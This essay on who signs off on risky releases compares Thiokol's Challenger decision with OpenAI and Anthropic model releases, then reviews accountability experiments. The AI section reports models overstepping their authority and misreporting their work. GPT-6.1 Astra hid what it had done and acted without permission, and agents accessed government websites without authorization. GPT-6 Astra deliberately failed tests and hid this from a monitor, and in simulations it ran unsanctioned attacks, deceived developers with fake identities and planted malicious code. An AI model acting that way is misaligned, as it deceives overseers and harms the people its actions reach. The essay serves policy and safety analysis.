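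There are good reasons to concentrate approval in one or two people. Everyone at the company knows whose agreement a release requires, and the approver cannot claim to have been responsible for only one part of the system. AI risks also span teams. A model's skill at hacking may be tolerable if monitoring works well but dangerous if the model can evade it, so somebody has to consider the findings on hacking and monitoring together, as a launch director does for the systems on a rocket.

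The choice of those one or two people can greatly change how much risk is accepted. In the earlier incentive model, a signer accepts any risk of disaster below c / (b × L), the signer's own loss from a delay divided by the expected loss from blame for a disaster. Suppose the chief executive and the safety officer are each certain to be blamed for a disaster and would each lose 500. The chief executive would lose 50 from a delay, and the safety officer 5. With these invented numbers, the chief executive accepts risks up to 10% and the safety officer up to 1%.

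If both have to agree, as at Anthropic, the effective limit is 1%. If the safety officer only advises, as the SAG does at OpenAI, it is 10%. Written advice can lower that limit, because an executive who overrules it and turns out to be wrong will look much worse. If that doubles the executive's potential loss to 1,000, the limit falls to 5%. But if refusing might damage the officer's relationship with the chief executive or lead to the officer's dismissal, so that c rises from 5 to 25, the officer's own limit rises from 1% to 5%. On these numbers, an insecure veto is no stricter than written advice.

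The people who approve NASA's launches face such pressures too, as Thiokol's managers and Griffin did. But the chief safety officer and chief engineer who dissented in 2006 had no ownership stake in the mission, and they could write their objections on the certificate. The SAG can disagree with OpenAI's leadership, but that leadership appoints its members, and OpenAI decides how much of their advice to publish.

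Outside assessors could supply some of the missing independence. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules for assessors include disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Like Anthropic's external reviewers, they can give the approver better evidence and make a bad decision more embarrassing, but a release does not require their agreement.

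The companies could also combine the two systems. Anthropic could ask the experts who already draft each part of a Risk Report to sign their parts, noting any reservations, before the chief executive and the RSO sign the whole. This would let specialists formally record a "no-go" without giving each of them a veto, and the two executives would still be responsible for how the parts fit together. It might also slow the process and lead some experts to add defensive caveats because their names are on the document. These problems would be more serious if the executives treated reservations as disloyalty rather than as information.

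## AI release decisions on the public record

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had made widely available. On 28 September, news broke that the company had dropped the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor safety test results. Outsiders rarely get to compare an AI company's decision to release one model with its decision, within a month, to withhold another.

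### The refusal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told him that the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its authority. It did not always tell users what it had and hadn't done. It would also press ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

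*OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was better at finishing demanding tasks without help, and that Jain said it had improved on "laziness". The improvement and the failure may be related, since a model that gives up less easily may also be less likely to stop when it meets a restriction. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against its unauthorized behaviour.

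Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but the statements that reporters quoted don't specify the bar or include any scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have held an earlier model to the same standard. Thiokol's first recommendation, by contrast, included a number, 53°F, that NASA could dispute.

Neither Stanciuc nor Beaumont names the person who made the decision. Jain explained it but did not necessarily make it. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the formal decision after the SAG has had a chance to advise. But a model needs that approval only if somebody still wants to release it. If the people preparing the launch withdrew the model because of the test results, there may never have been a formal refusal.

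The refusal looked likely to hurt OpenAI's business. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, so OpenAI still had a new model to offer, and it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the one it held back. Another incident would also have been unusually damaging at that time. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump. In terms of the earlier incentive model, a delay hurt the company less than usual and a disaster would have hurt it more. The refusal could therefore reflect a lower threshold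 for saying no, better evidence of danger, or both.

### The approval of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's main worry about GPT-6 Astra had been hacking. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. A model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

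OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August. The paper also describes new monitoring software that alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Whoever wants to continue has to show that it is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had been expected to prove that a launch was unsafe.

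By 1 September, OpenAI had decided, despite mixed test results, that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It had also concluded that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, contains much of the evidence. In one test, experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. It took 29 hours to break through the protections of a web browser version that turned out to lack some defences, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

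The case for the safeguards rested largely on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, the older model tried to get into decoy systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

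Other results were worrying. OpenAI told the model to fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this behavior reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had limited time before the release and could not complete some of its monitoring tests. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that even if no failures were observed, the model may not be reliable in other settings.

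AISI published further results on 28 September, the same day as the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, Jackson reports. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

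OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but these findings cast doubt on how safe the approved model was. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from GPT-6 Astra, which by AISI's measure was itself worse than earlier models in one respect. Comparison with a predecessor is useful only if the predecessor was safe enough. The last line of Thiokol's telefax had the same weakness, because it compared the boosters to those of January 1985.

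The path to approval is clearer for GPT-6 Astra than for its successor. An internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and then "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. "OpenAI leadership" could refer to Altman or a delegate. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman, the company's president, promoted the model to reporters as a "generational leap", but that does not show that he approved its release.

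OpenAI responded to the Critical rating by delaying parts of the work, adding safeguards and restricting access. These steps followed from a written threshold, which works more like a launch commit criterion than a signature. Leadership may have demanded some of the protections, or simply approved a plan that staff had already worked out.

### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar uncertainty when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore made the model harder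 to steal and added safeguards against a narrow range of dangerous requests.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decided whether the protections were adequate. Outsiders could identify both people, because Dario Amodei was chief executive and Anthropic had announced Jared Kaplan's appointment as RSO the previous October. It is harder to identify the people OpenAI means by "leadership".

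Anthropic and Thiokol both had inconclusive data, but Anthropic responded with more protection. One reason is that its policy already prescribed stronger safeguards in case of doubt, so the signers did not need the courage to invent that rule under pressure from a customer. They also had an easier choice than Thiokol's managers, because Anthropic could release the model with extra protection on the same day, while there was no way to launch Challenger with restrictions.

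That middle option makes it easier for a company to take precautions, but gives it more chances to persuade itself that a partial measure is enough. Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had revised its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The change may have been a realistic correction, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before the two executives had to decide whether the company met it.

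### METR's check on an Anthropic Risk Report

In August 2026, while OpenAI was pausing some of its work, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders could partly check that claim against Anthropic's Risk Reports, each of which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve. In one, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026.

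METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its assessment as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

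METR could therefore accept the two executives' conclusion and still criticize how Anthropic had supported it. Outcome accountability would have missed the problem, since nobody has a reason to review a low-risk decision that turns out harmless. The distinction matters more as models improve. If the risk is low because models have limited ability, the approval becomes less reliable with each more capable model, even if every safeguard works as well as before.

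A hypothetical example shows why the methods matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high before the assessment, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it detects a high risk nine times out of ten, a reassuring result lowers that chance to about 1%. If it detects a high risk only half the time, the chance falls only to about 5%. The executives could sign the same conclusion in both cases, and only someone who examined the methods would know how much reassurance their approval should give.

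METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone checking the approval from published material alone would have formed too favourable a view. There may be good security reasons to withhold such examples, but outside reviewers then need access to them and the freedom to report that the examples changed their minds.

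The review came after the approval, so it could not have changed that decision. It could still influence the next one if the executives, expecting public criticism, send back a weak argument before they sign. Outsiders would probably never learn that a draft had been sent back, so they can check the quality of an approved report much more easily than the effect of requiring approval.

### Whether a company should decide alone

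Jackson gives OpenAI credit for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra but thinks that no private company should be making such decisions. Companies have a strong financial incentive to offer the best model, and a competitor may take advantage of any delay, so OpenAI's good decision in September does not guarantee one from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI in the future. He also distrusts OpenAI in particular, because it repeatedly failed to contain its models and took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

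A reader replied under his article that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. That is mostly a claim about ownership, but a stronger argument is that the company knows more about the model than outsiders do. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and OpenAI's Safeguards Report contains details that might help attackers if published. AISI had less evidence, because up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in its long simulated cyberattacks. An outside official relying on such partial evidence might stop safe models and approve dangerous ones.

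I think a company's knowledge of its model is a better reason to involve it in the release decision than to leave it in sole charge. The company can share much of what it knows with outsiders in confidence, as METR's access to withheld examples shows, but its financial interest stays with the company. AISI also found attacks by GPT-6 Astra that seem at odds with OpenAI's description of the model as better aligned. But an outside decision-maker would need enough time and expertise to use the evidence, and AISI did not have time for all the tests it wanted to run.

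### Government intervention in June 2026

Governments have interests of their own, and their involvement can make it less clear who is answerable. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework for early government access to models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the result was licensing in practice.

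Later that month, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) traced the request to conversations with the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office, but did not name an individual official as the approver.

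If one of those approved customers had used GPT-5.6 to attack a bank, OpenAI and the officials would each have had a partial excuse. OpenAI could have pointed out that officials had approved the customer, and the officials could have replied that OpenAI built the model, designed its safeguards and agreed to their request. An investigator would first have had to establish whether the arrangement was really voluntary.

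Adding a second approver does not always make a decision stricter. In the earlier incentive model, a sole signer accepts risks up to 1%. If a company executive and a government official have the same stakes but each expects only half the blame, each accepts risks up to 2%, so requiring both to agree sets the limit at 2%. The official would improve the decision only by bringing different information or incentives. This is plausible, since a government may know more about hostile hackers and lose less money from a delay.

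Dividing the question in two would make it clearer who was accountable. The company could name the person who approved the model's safeguards, and the government could name the official who approved each customer. Someone would still have to judge whether those safeguards made it safe to give a particular customer access.

### Comparing the decisions

| Decision | Recommendation | Decision-maker | Public identification | Effect of the sign-off |
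|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, refused | Researchers raised concerns | Unclear | No decision-maker named in news reports | Unknown; the refusal may have come before any formal approval |
| GPT-6 Astra, released | SAG | OpenAI's leadership | Collective description | Unknown; a written threshold led to delays and restrictions |
| Claude Opus 4, released with ASL-3 | Anthropic's experts | Chief executive and RSO | By office | Unknown; the policy already favoured precaution |
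| Anthropic's Risk Report, approved | Anthropic's experts, with staff criticism | Chief executive and RSO | By office | Unknown; METR criticised the evidence afterward |
| GPT-5.6, released in stages | Two government offices asked for limits | OpenAI for the model, officials for each customer | Offices only | The government's request restricted access |

The last column is mostly unknown because all five decisions come from two companies that already had approval rules, and we can't see what the same people would have decided without those rules. Comparing these companies with ones that have weaker rules would not show this either, because the companies also differ in their models, finances and attitudes to risk.

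The companies also wrote most of the evidence. OpenAI chose which tests to publish for GPT-6 Astra and how much to explain about GPT-6.1. AISI and METR supplied the main independent checks, and both found weaknesses that suggest the companies' accounts are somewhat too favorable. There may have been other refusals that never became public because nobody had announced a launch date.

Refused AI releases are in one way easier to study than cancelled launches, because the refused model still exists and can be tested. When a launch director calls off a countdown, nobody can find out what would have happened to that rocket in that weather. OpenAI could let outside evaluators run GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it refused to release, in a secure environment alongside the model it released, without telling them which was which. If the refused model did more harm in their tests, that would be some evidence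 that the company's process can tell dangerous models from safer ones.

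## Experiments on whether accountability improves judgment

Researchers can test whether accountability improves judgment by giving two groups of people the same decision, telling only one group that it will have to justify its answer, and comparing the results. This comparison is not possible for past launches or AI releases. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has run many of these experiments, told Beck (*The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, 2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but that most forms of it do not improve their judgment.

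### When accountability makes people think harder

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and looked for what separated the helpful forms from the others. They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience that:

- has views they do not know
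- is well informed
- wants an accurate answer
- cares more about how they reached the answer than about which answer they gave
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Most of these conditions rule out an easier response. Someone who knows what the audience thinks can agree with it. Tetlock told Beck that people often do this without noticing, and that some return to their old opinion once the audience has gone. Someone who has already decided can put all their effort into justifying the decision. An ill-informed audience may accept any plausible explanation. People who think the audience has no right to ask may assert their opinion more strongly or lose interest in the task.

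Careful thought corrects only some mistakes. According to *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, accountability reduces biases only if people know about it before they start, and only if the biases come from neglecting relevant evidence or from paying too little attention to how they are deciding. An official who skipped the test data may do better after reading it. But however conscientious they were, Thiokol's managers could not have known how fast a cold O-ring would seal, because nobody had measured it.

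Extra effort can also make judgment worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, by Tetlock and Mellers, cites two experiments by Tetlock and Richard Boettger. In 1989, they asked participants to predict students' grades. Those who had to justify their predictions were influenced more by irrelevant details about the student, apparently because they were trying to use all the information they had. In 1994, participants judged whether a drug that would help some patients and harm others should be on the market, and accountability made them more reluctant to admit a new drug. Tetlock and Mellers point out that unless accountability changes what information people use or how well they use it, it can only change the mix of errors. In that case, it shifts the decision threshold without improving people's ability to discriminate between cases.

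### Conforming, thinking and defending

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested two of the conditions, early notice and an audience with unknown views, on 325 people. Participants gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and the death penalty. They also wrote down their thoughts on each issue, about half of them before giving their opinions and the rest afterward. Some answered anonymously, while the others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. The experimenters told some of this second group that the other participant was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and the rest nothing about the person's views.

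Two scorers then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant seeing only one side of an issue, 3 meant recognising at least two, and 5 meant working out how they fit together.

| Audience | Thoughts written before the opinion | Thoughts written after the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

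Among people who had not yet given an opinion, expecting to face someone whose views they didn't know raised complexity by about half a point. The reported test statistics imply an effect of roughly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Among people who had just given their opinion, the same expectation lowered complexity by a quarter of a point, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations, as they collected arguments for what they had already said.

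Participants who knew the views of the person they would answer to tended to shift their own views toward that person's. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, unaccountable participants averaged 4.80, those expecting to answer to a liberal averaged 5.48, and those expecting to answer to a conservative averaged 4.36. The shift occurred only when participants had time to write down their thoughts first. They seem to have persuaded themselves by imagining the other person's arguments.

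The experimenters also had all the accountable participants sign their names, to strengthen their sense of responsibility. Whether these participants thought harder, conformed or became defensive depended on when they committed themselves and what they knew about the audience.

The experiment measured the complexity of participants' thinking, not its accuracy. None of the four issues had a right answer, so Tetlock and colleagues could not test whether anyone got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even the highest-scoring group averaged well below the score for recognising two sides of an issue.

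Professionals also conformed in *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study by Brown in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

### Standing by a failing decision

People may also defend an earlier decision by putting more money into it. In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 business students to allocate research funds in a fictional company. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned it was doing badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Those who believed someone else had chosen it gave it about $9 million. If the same thing happens with approvals, a manager who has certified a rocket will be slow to withdraw the certification.

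Attempts to replicate Staw's experiment have had mixed success. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support.

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw tested whether accountability could make people stop putting money into a failing choice. Participants ran a brewery's marketing, chose one of two beers to support, learned that it was selling badly and then divided more money between the two. Those who expected to explain how they had decided put less into the failing beer, while those who expected to be judged on their results tended to put in more.

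This result became a standard argument for process accountability, but it has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2021, even in a second experiment with a stronger manipulation than the original. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, found in two experiments that neither process nor outcome accountability affected a different bias, the tendency to avoid losses even at the expense of larger gains. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports that neither kind improved moral judgments. A company therefore can't count on its executives to abandon a bad plan just because they have to explain their reasoning.

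### Judging people by their process or by their results

In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two kinds of accountability by asking participants to estimate how likely it was that particular people held certain attitudes. Participants who had to explain their method gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning that what they called 70% likely was true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared accountability for results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because it gave people a reason to be accurate but no guidance on how.

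Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) note that the people who had to explain their method also used more irrelevant information. They tested process accountability themselves and stated the result in their title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability when each clue counted separately, but it lost this advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Launch and AI release decisions often involve this second kind of problem, because one hazard can make another worse.

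In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) doubt that laboratory comparisons of the two were fair. Participants under process accountability usually didn't know what the experimenters considered a good process, so they had to think of one that almost anybody would accept. Employees generally do know what their managers consider good practice, and can follow it without thinking. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. They typically told people under process accountability that an interviewer would ask about their reasoning, which suggests respect for their opinion. People under outcome accountability sometimes met nobody and received only a bonus for getting the right answer.

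Outcome accountability can also make people less likely to follow good rules. Patil and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave participants a simple rule for a task that involved chance. Participants who were accountable for accuracy were less likely to use the rule because they were trying to beat it. They did worse, since the rule was better than their own judgment. A launch team with a strong incentive to be right might start making exceptions to its launch commit criteria.

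#### A ten-month forecasting tournament

The best evidence for outcome accountability comes from a much longer experiment. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues studied 1,850 forecasters in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017). From August 2014 to June 2015, the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. They could change their estimates until each question closed.

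The researchers gave all participants the same forecasting training, then randomly assigned them to three groups. The first would be scored only on accuracy, the second only on process, and the third on both equally. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of how useful each person's written reasoning was.

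Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gives and what happens. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The table gives the scores for each group's averaged forecasts. The last column converts each score into the probability a forecaster would have to give the right answer on every two-answer question to get the same score.

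| Accountable for | Mean Brier score | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

Forecasters held accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those held accountable for process by 0.23 standard deviations, a small difference but too large to attribute to chance. Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on the later ones.

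Part of the gap may be due to feedback. The outcome group learned its accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group could see how events had turned out, but it received only monthly process scores and got no detailed breakdown of its accuracy until the season ended. It's also unclear how much of the gain was in discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, because Brier scores also improve when forecasters attach better-fitting probabilities to those events.

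Having to explain a forecast helped other people forecast better. Raters who read the process group's explanations changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group, and about 85% of all such changes were improvements. The group accountable for both was nearly as persuasive (9.9%) and was closer to the outcome group in accuracy, so a mixed system looks attractive.

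Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability and found a larger difference, 0.49 standard deviations. This comparison is much weaker evidence because the two groups were not well matched. For example, the unaccountable forecasters had received no training, although training made no significant difference among accountable forecasters.

Forecasters in the tournament had many chances to learn from their mistakes. An executive who approves a few AI releases a year has far fewer, and may never find out how close a release came to disaster. That executive is in roughly the same position as a forecaster on the early questions, when outcome accountability had no advantage.

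When disasters are rare, a signer can also earn a good record without any skill. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of forecasting summer rain in Phoenix, Arizona, where someone who always predicts a dry day will nearly always be right. A person who said "go" to all 135 shuttle flights without looking at any evidence would have been right 133 times.

### Shared responsibility and automated advice

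Long lists of signers raise the question of whether people think less when they share a judgment. Elizabeth Weldon and Gina Gargano studied this in *Cognitive effort in additive task groups* (1985). In the first of two experiments, 23 men rated job descriptions. Some believed they alone were responsible for the ratings, and others believed they shared the task. Weldon and Gargano fitted mathematical models to the ratings to see how much of the information each man had used. The men who shared responsibility put in less mental effort.

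Their 1988 experiments added accountability. Among people who shared the task, those who did not expect to explain their ratings again used simpler strategies, while those who did used more complex ones. The evidence is limited and the task was unimportant, but the results suggest that a launch poll with many stations need not make the people at each one careless if they all expect to explain their answers, an expectation that a bare "go" doesn't create.

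Someone who approves a decision on a machine's advice is also, in a sense, sharing the work. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied students on a simulated flight task with an automated monitor that was usually right. Students missed problems that the monitor failed to announce and followed its wrong instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted them. Both mistakes were less common when students were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

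Professional pilots reacted differently in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Telling 25 airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no difference to these errors, but the pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer mistakes. Those pilots may have been more careful people to begin with, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. The results suggest that an extra signature may add little for professionals who already expect to answer for their work.

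Generative AI makes the problem harder because it can justify its recommendations persuasively. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that people feel less answerable when they can say the model suggested something, or when no policy states who should check it. Naming the final decision-maker in advance should counteract this. The argument is plausible and consistent with the flight experiments. However, an executive who doubts an AI model's test results may have no independent way to check them, whereas a student who distrusts an automated monitor can look at another instrument.

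### The study that put signatures first

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a signature. The best-known attempt to do so turned out to rest on bad data. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in the journal PNAS that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than afterward. They argued that signing first reminds people of their moral standards in time to affect what they write.

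In their first experiment, 101 people solved number puzzles for money, reported their own scores and filled in a mock tax form. The researchers reported that 37% of those who signed the form at the top overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who did not sign. They also described a field experiment with an insurance company, in which customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 miles (about 10%) more than those who signed last. Because higher mileage can mean a higher premium, customers who signed first appeared to be reporting more honestly.

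In 2020, all five authors and two other researchers reported no benefit from signing first, either in five experiments with 4,559 participants in total or in a close repeat of the first experiment with 1,235 more. They also reexamined the insurance data. The two groups of cars had differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed the form, which should not happen if the company had assigned customers at random.

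The following August, the blog Data Colada, which three behavioural scientists run, published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The supposed mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000 and stopped abruptly there, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances and a few drive much farther. PNAS retracted the paper in September 2021. Two years later, Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the paper's first experiment.

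The retraction removes one popular reason to think that a signature improves behaviour, but it has little bearing on whether requiring an engineer or executive to approve a decision makes that person more careful. Shu and colleagues studied whether where people sign a form affects whether they lie about facts they know. Joseph Kilminster, who signed Thiokol's telefax, had to judge something he did not know, and nobody has shown that he misrepresented his own opinion.

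The 1999 review supports telling people early that they will have to explain their decisions, which is different from having them sign early. An early signature could do the opposite of what its advocates want if the signer feels committed and starts defending the decision, as participants in the 1989 study did after stating their opinions.

Naming the person responsible for a decision may have less effect than also requiring that person to explain it. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) of how accountability affects the performance ratings people give. The effect varied greatly, depending partly on whether the researchers only identified the raters or made them justify their ratings.

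### What students in a laboratory don't risk

Most participants in these experiments had very little to lose. In the earlier incentive model, L is the signer's personal loss after a disaster, and it would be close to zero for a student who faces at worst an awkward conversation. Accountable participants in the 1989 experiment felt more nervous than the others but also reported having more fun, which is unlikely to be true of a manager deciding whether to approve a launch that could kill seven people.

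It's unclear which way this biases the results. Higher stakes might make people study the evidence much more closely than students do, but they could equally strengthen the urge to please a powerful customer or defend a decision that has already cost millions. Also, few laboratory tasks let people protect themselves by refusing.

A student in an experiment also decides alone, in under an hour, on a question someone else chose. Launch managers have years of training and colleagues they must keep working with, and they can influence which questions reach the meeting. Tetlock told Beck that people in public life answer to several audiences at once and are skilled at presenting themselves to each. A researcher can distinguish conformity from self-criticism in a laboratory because she controls what participants know about the audience. To people outside a company, an executive who changes a decision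 after criticism could be showing either conformity or self-criticism.

The experiments are therefore better for identifying what can go wrong with a sign-off than for predicting how large its benefit will be.

### Thiokol and the AI companies against the 1999 conditions

Kilminster was asked to sign after Thiokol's managers had decided to recommend launching. The 1989 results suggest that someone in his position would give reasons for launching rather than doubts, but the telefax contains both. Allan McDonald also expected to have to sign, but he had not committed himself to launching, and he refused to sign.

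Anthropic's chief executive and RSO know months ahead that they will have to approve a Risk Report, so they seem to meet this condition. But many of the models in a report are already available to the public when they approve it. For those models, they are justifying a decision they have already made, which is when people in the experiment became defensive. OpenAI's leadership has to approve a model before its public launch, which is better timing, although a planned launch date can also feel like a commitment.

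Thiokol's managers knew what their audience thought once George Hardy of Marshall had said he was appalled. The experiments suggest that people in that situation will move toward the audience's view if they have time to think, and the managers had half an hour off the line. But the experiments don't fully explain Thiokol's reversal. Thiokol had already told NASA not to launch, and participants in the 1989 experiment who had stated an opinion went on to defend it. Unlike Thiokol's managers, however, those participants weren't talking to their most important customer.

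AI executives can also guess what most of their audiences think. Investors usually want a competitive product, and an evaluator such as METR has published its doubts. A company could make its audience less predictable by choosing the outside reviewer only after the executives have approved the report. The executives would then have to prepare for different kinds of objections, much like the participants who knew nothing about their discussion partner.

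Hardy and Lawrence Mulloy knew the boosters well, so Thiokol's immediate audience was well informed. William Lucas, who saw the telefax the next morning, did not know how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are better placed than Lucas was because they receive the staff's criticism with each Risk Report. Outside evaluators can also be well informed if they get enough access and time.

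Mulloy said he had asked for Thiokol's "rationale", but by the witnesses' accounts, NASA asked only whether anyone disagreed, not how the managers had reached their new position. METR's review, which accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised its methods, is closer to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend. An executive who expects such a review can't rely on avoiding criticism just by reaching a conclusion the reviewer accepts.

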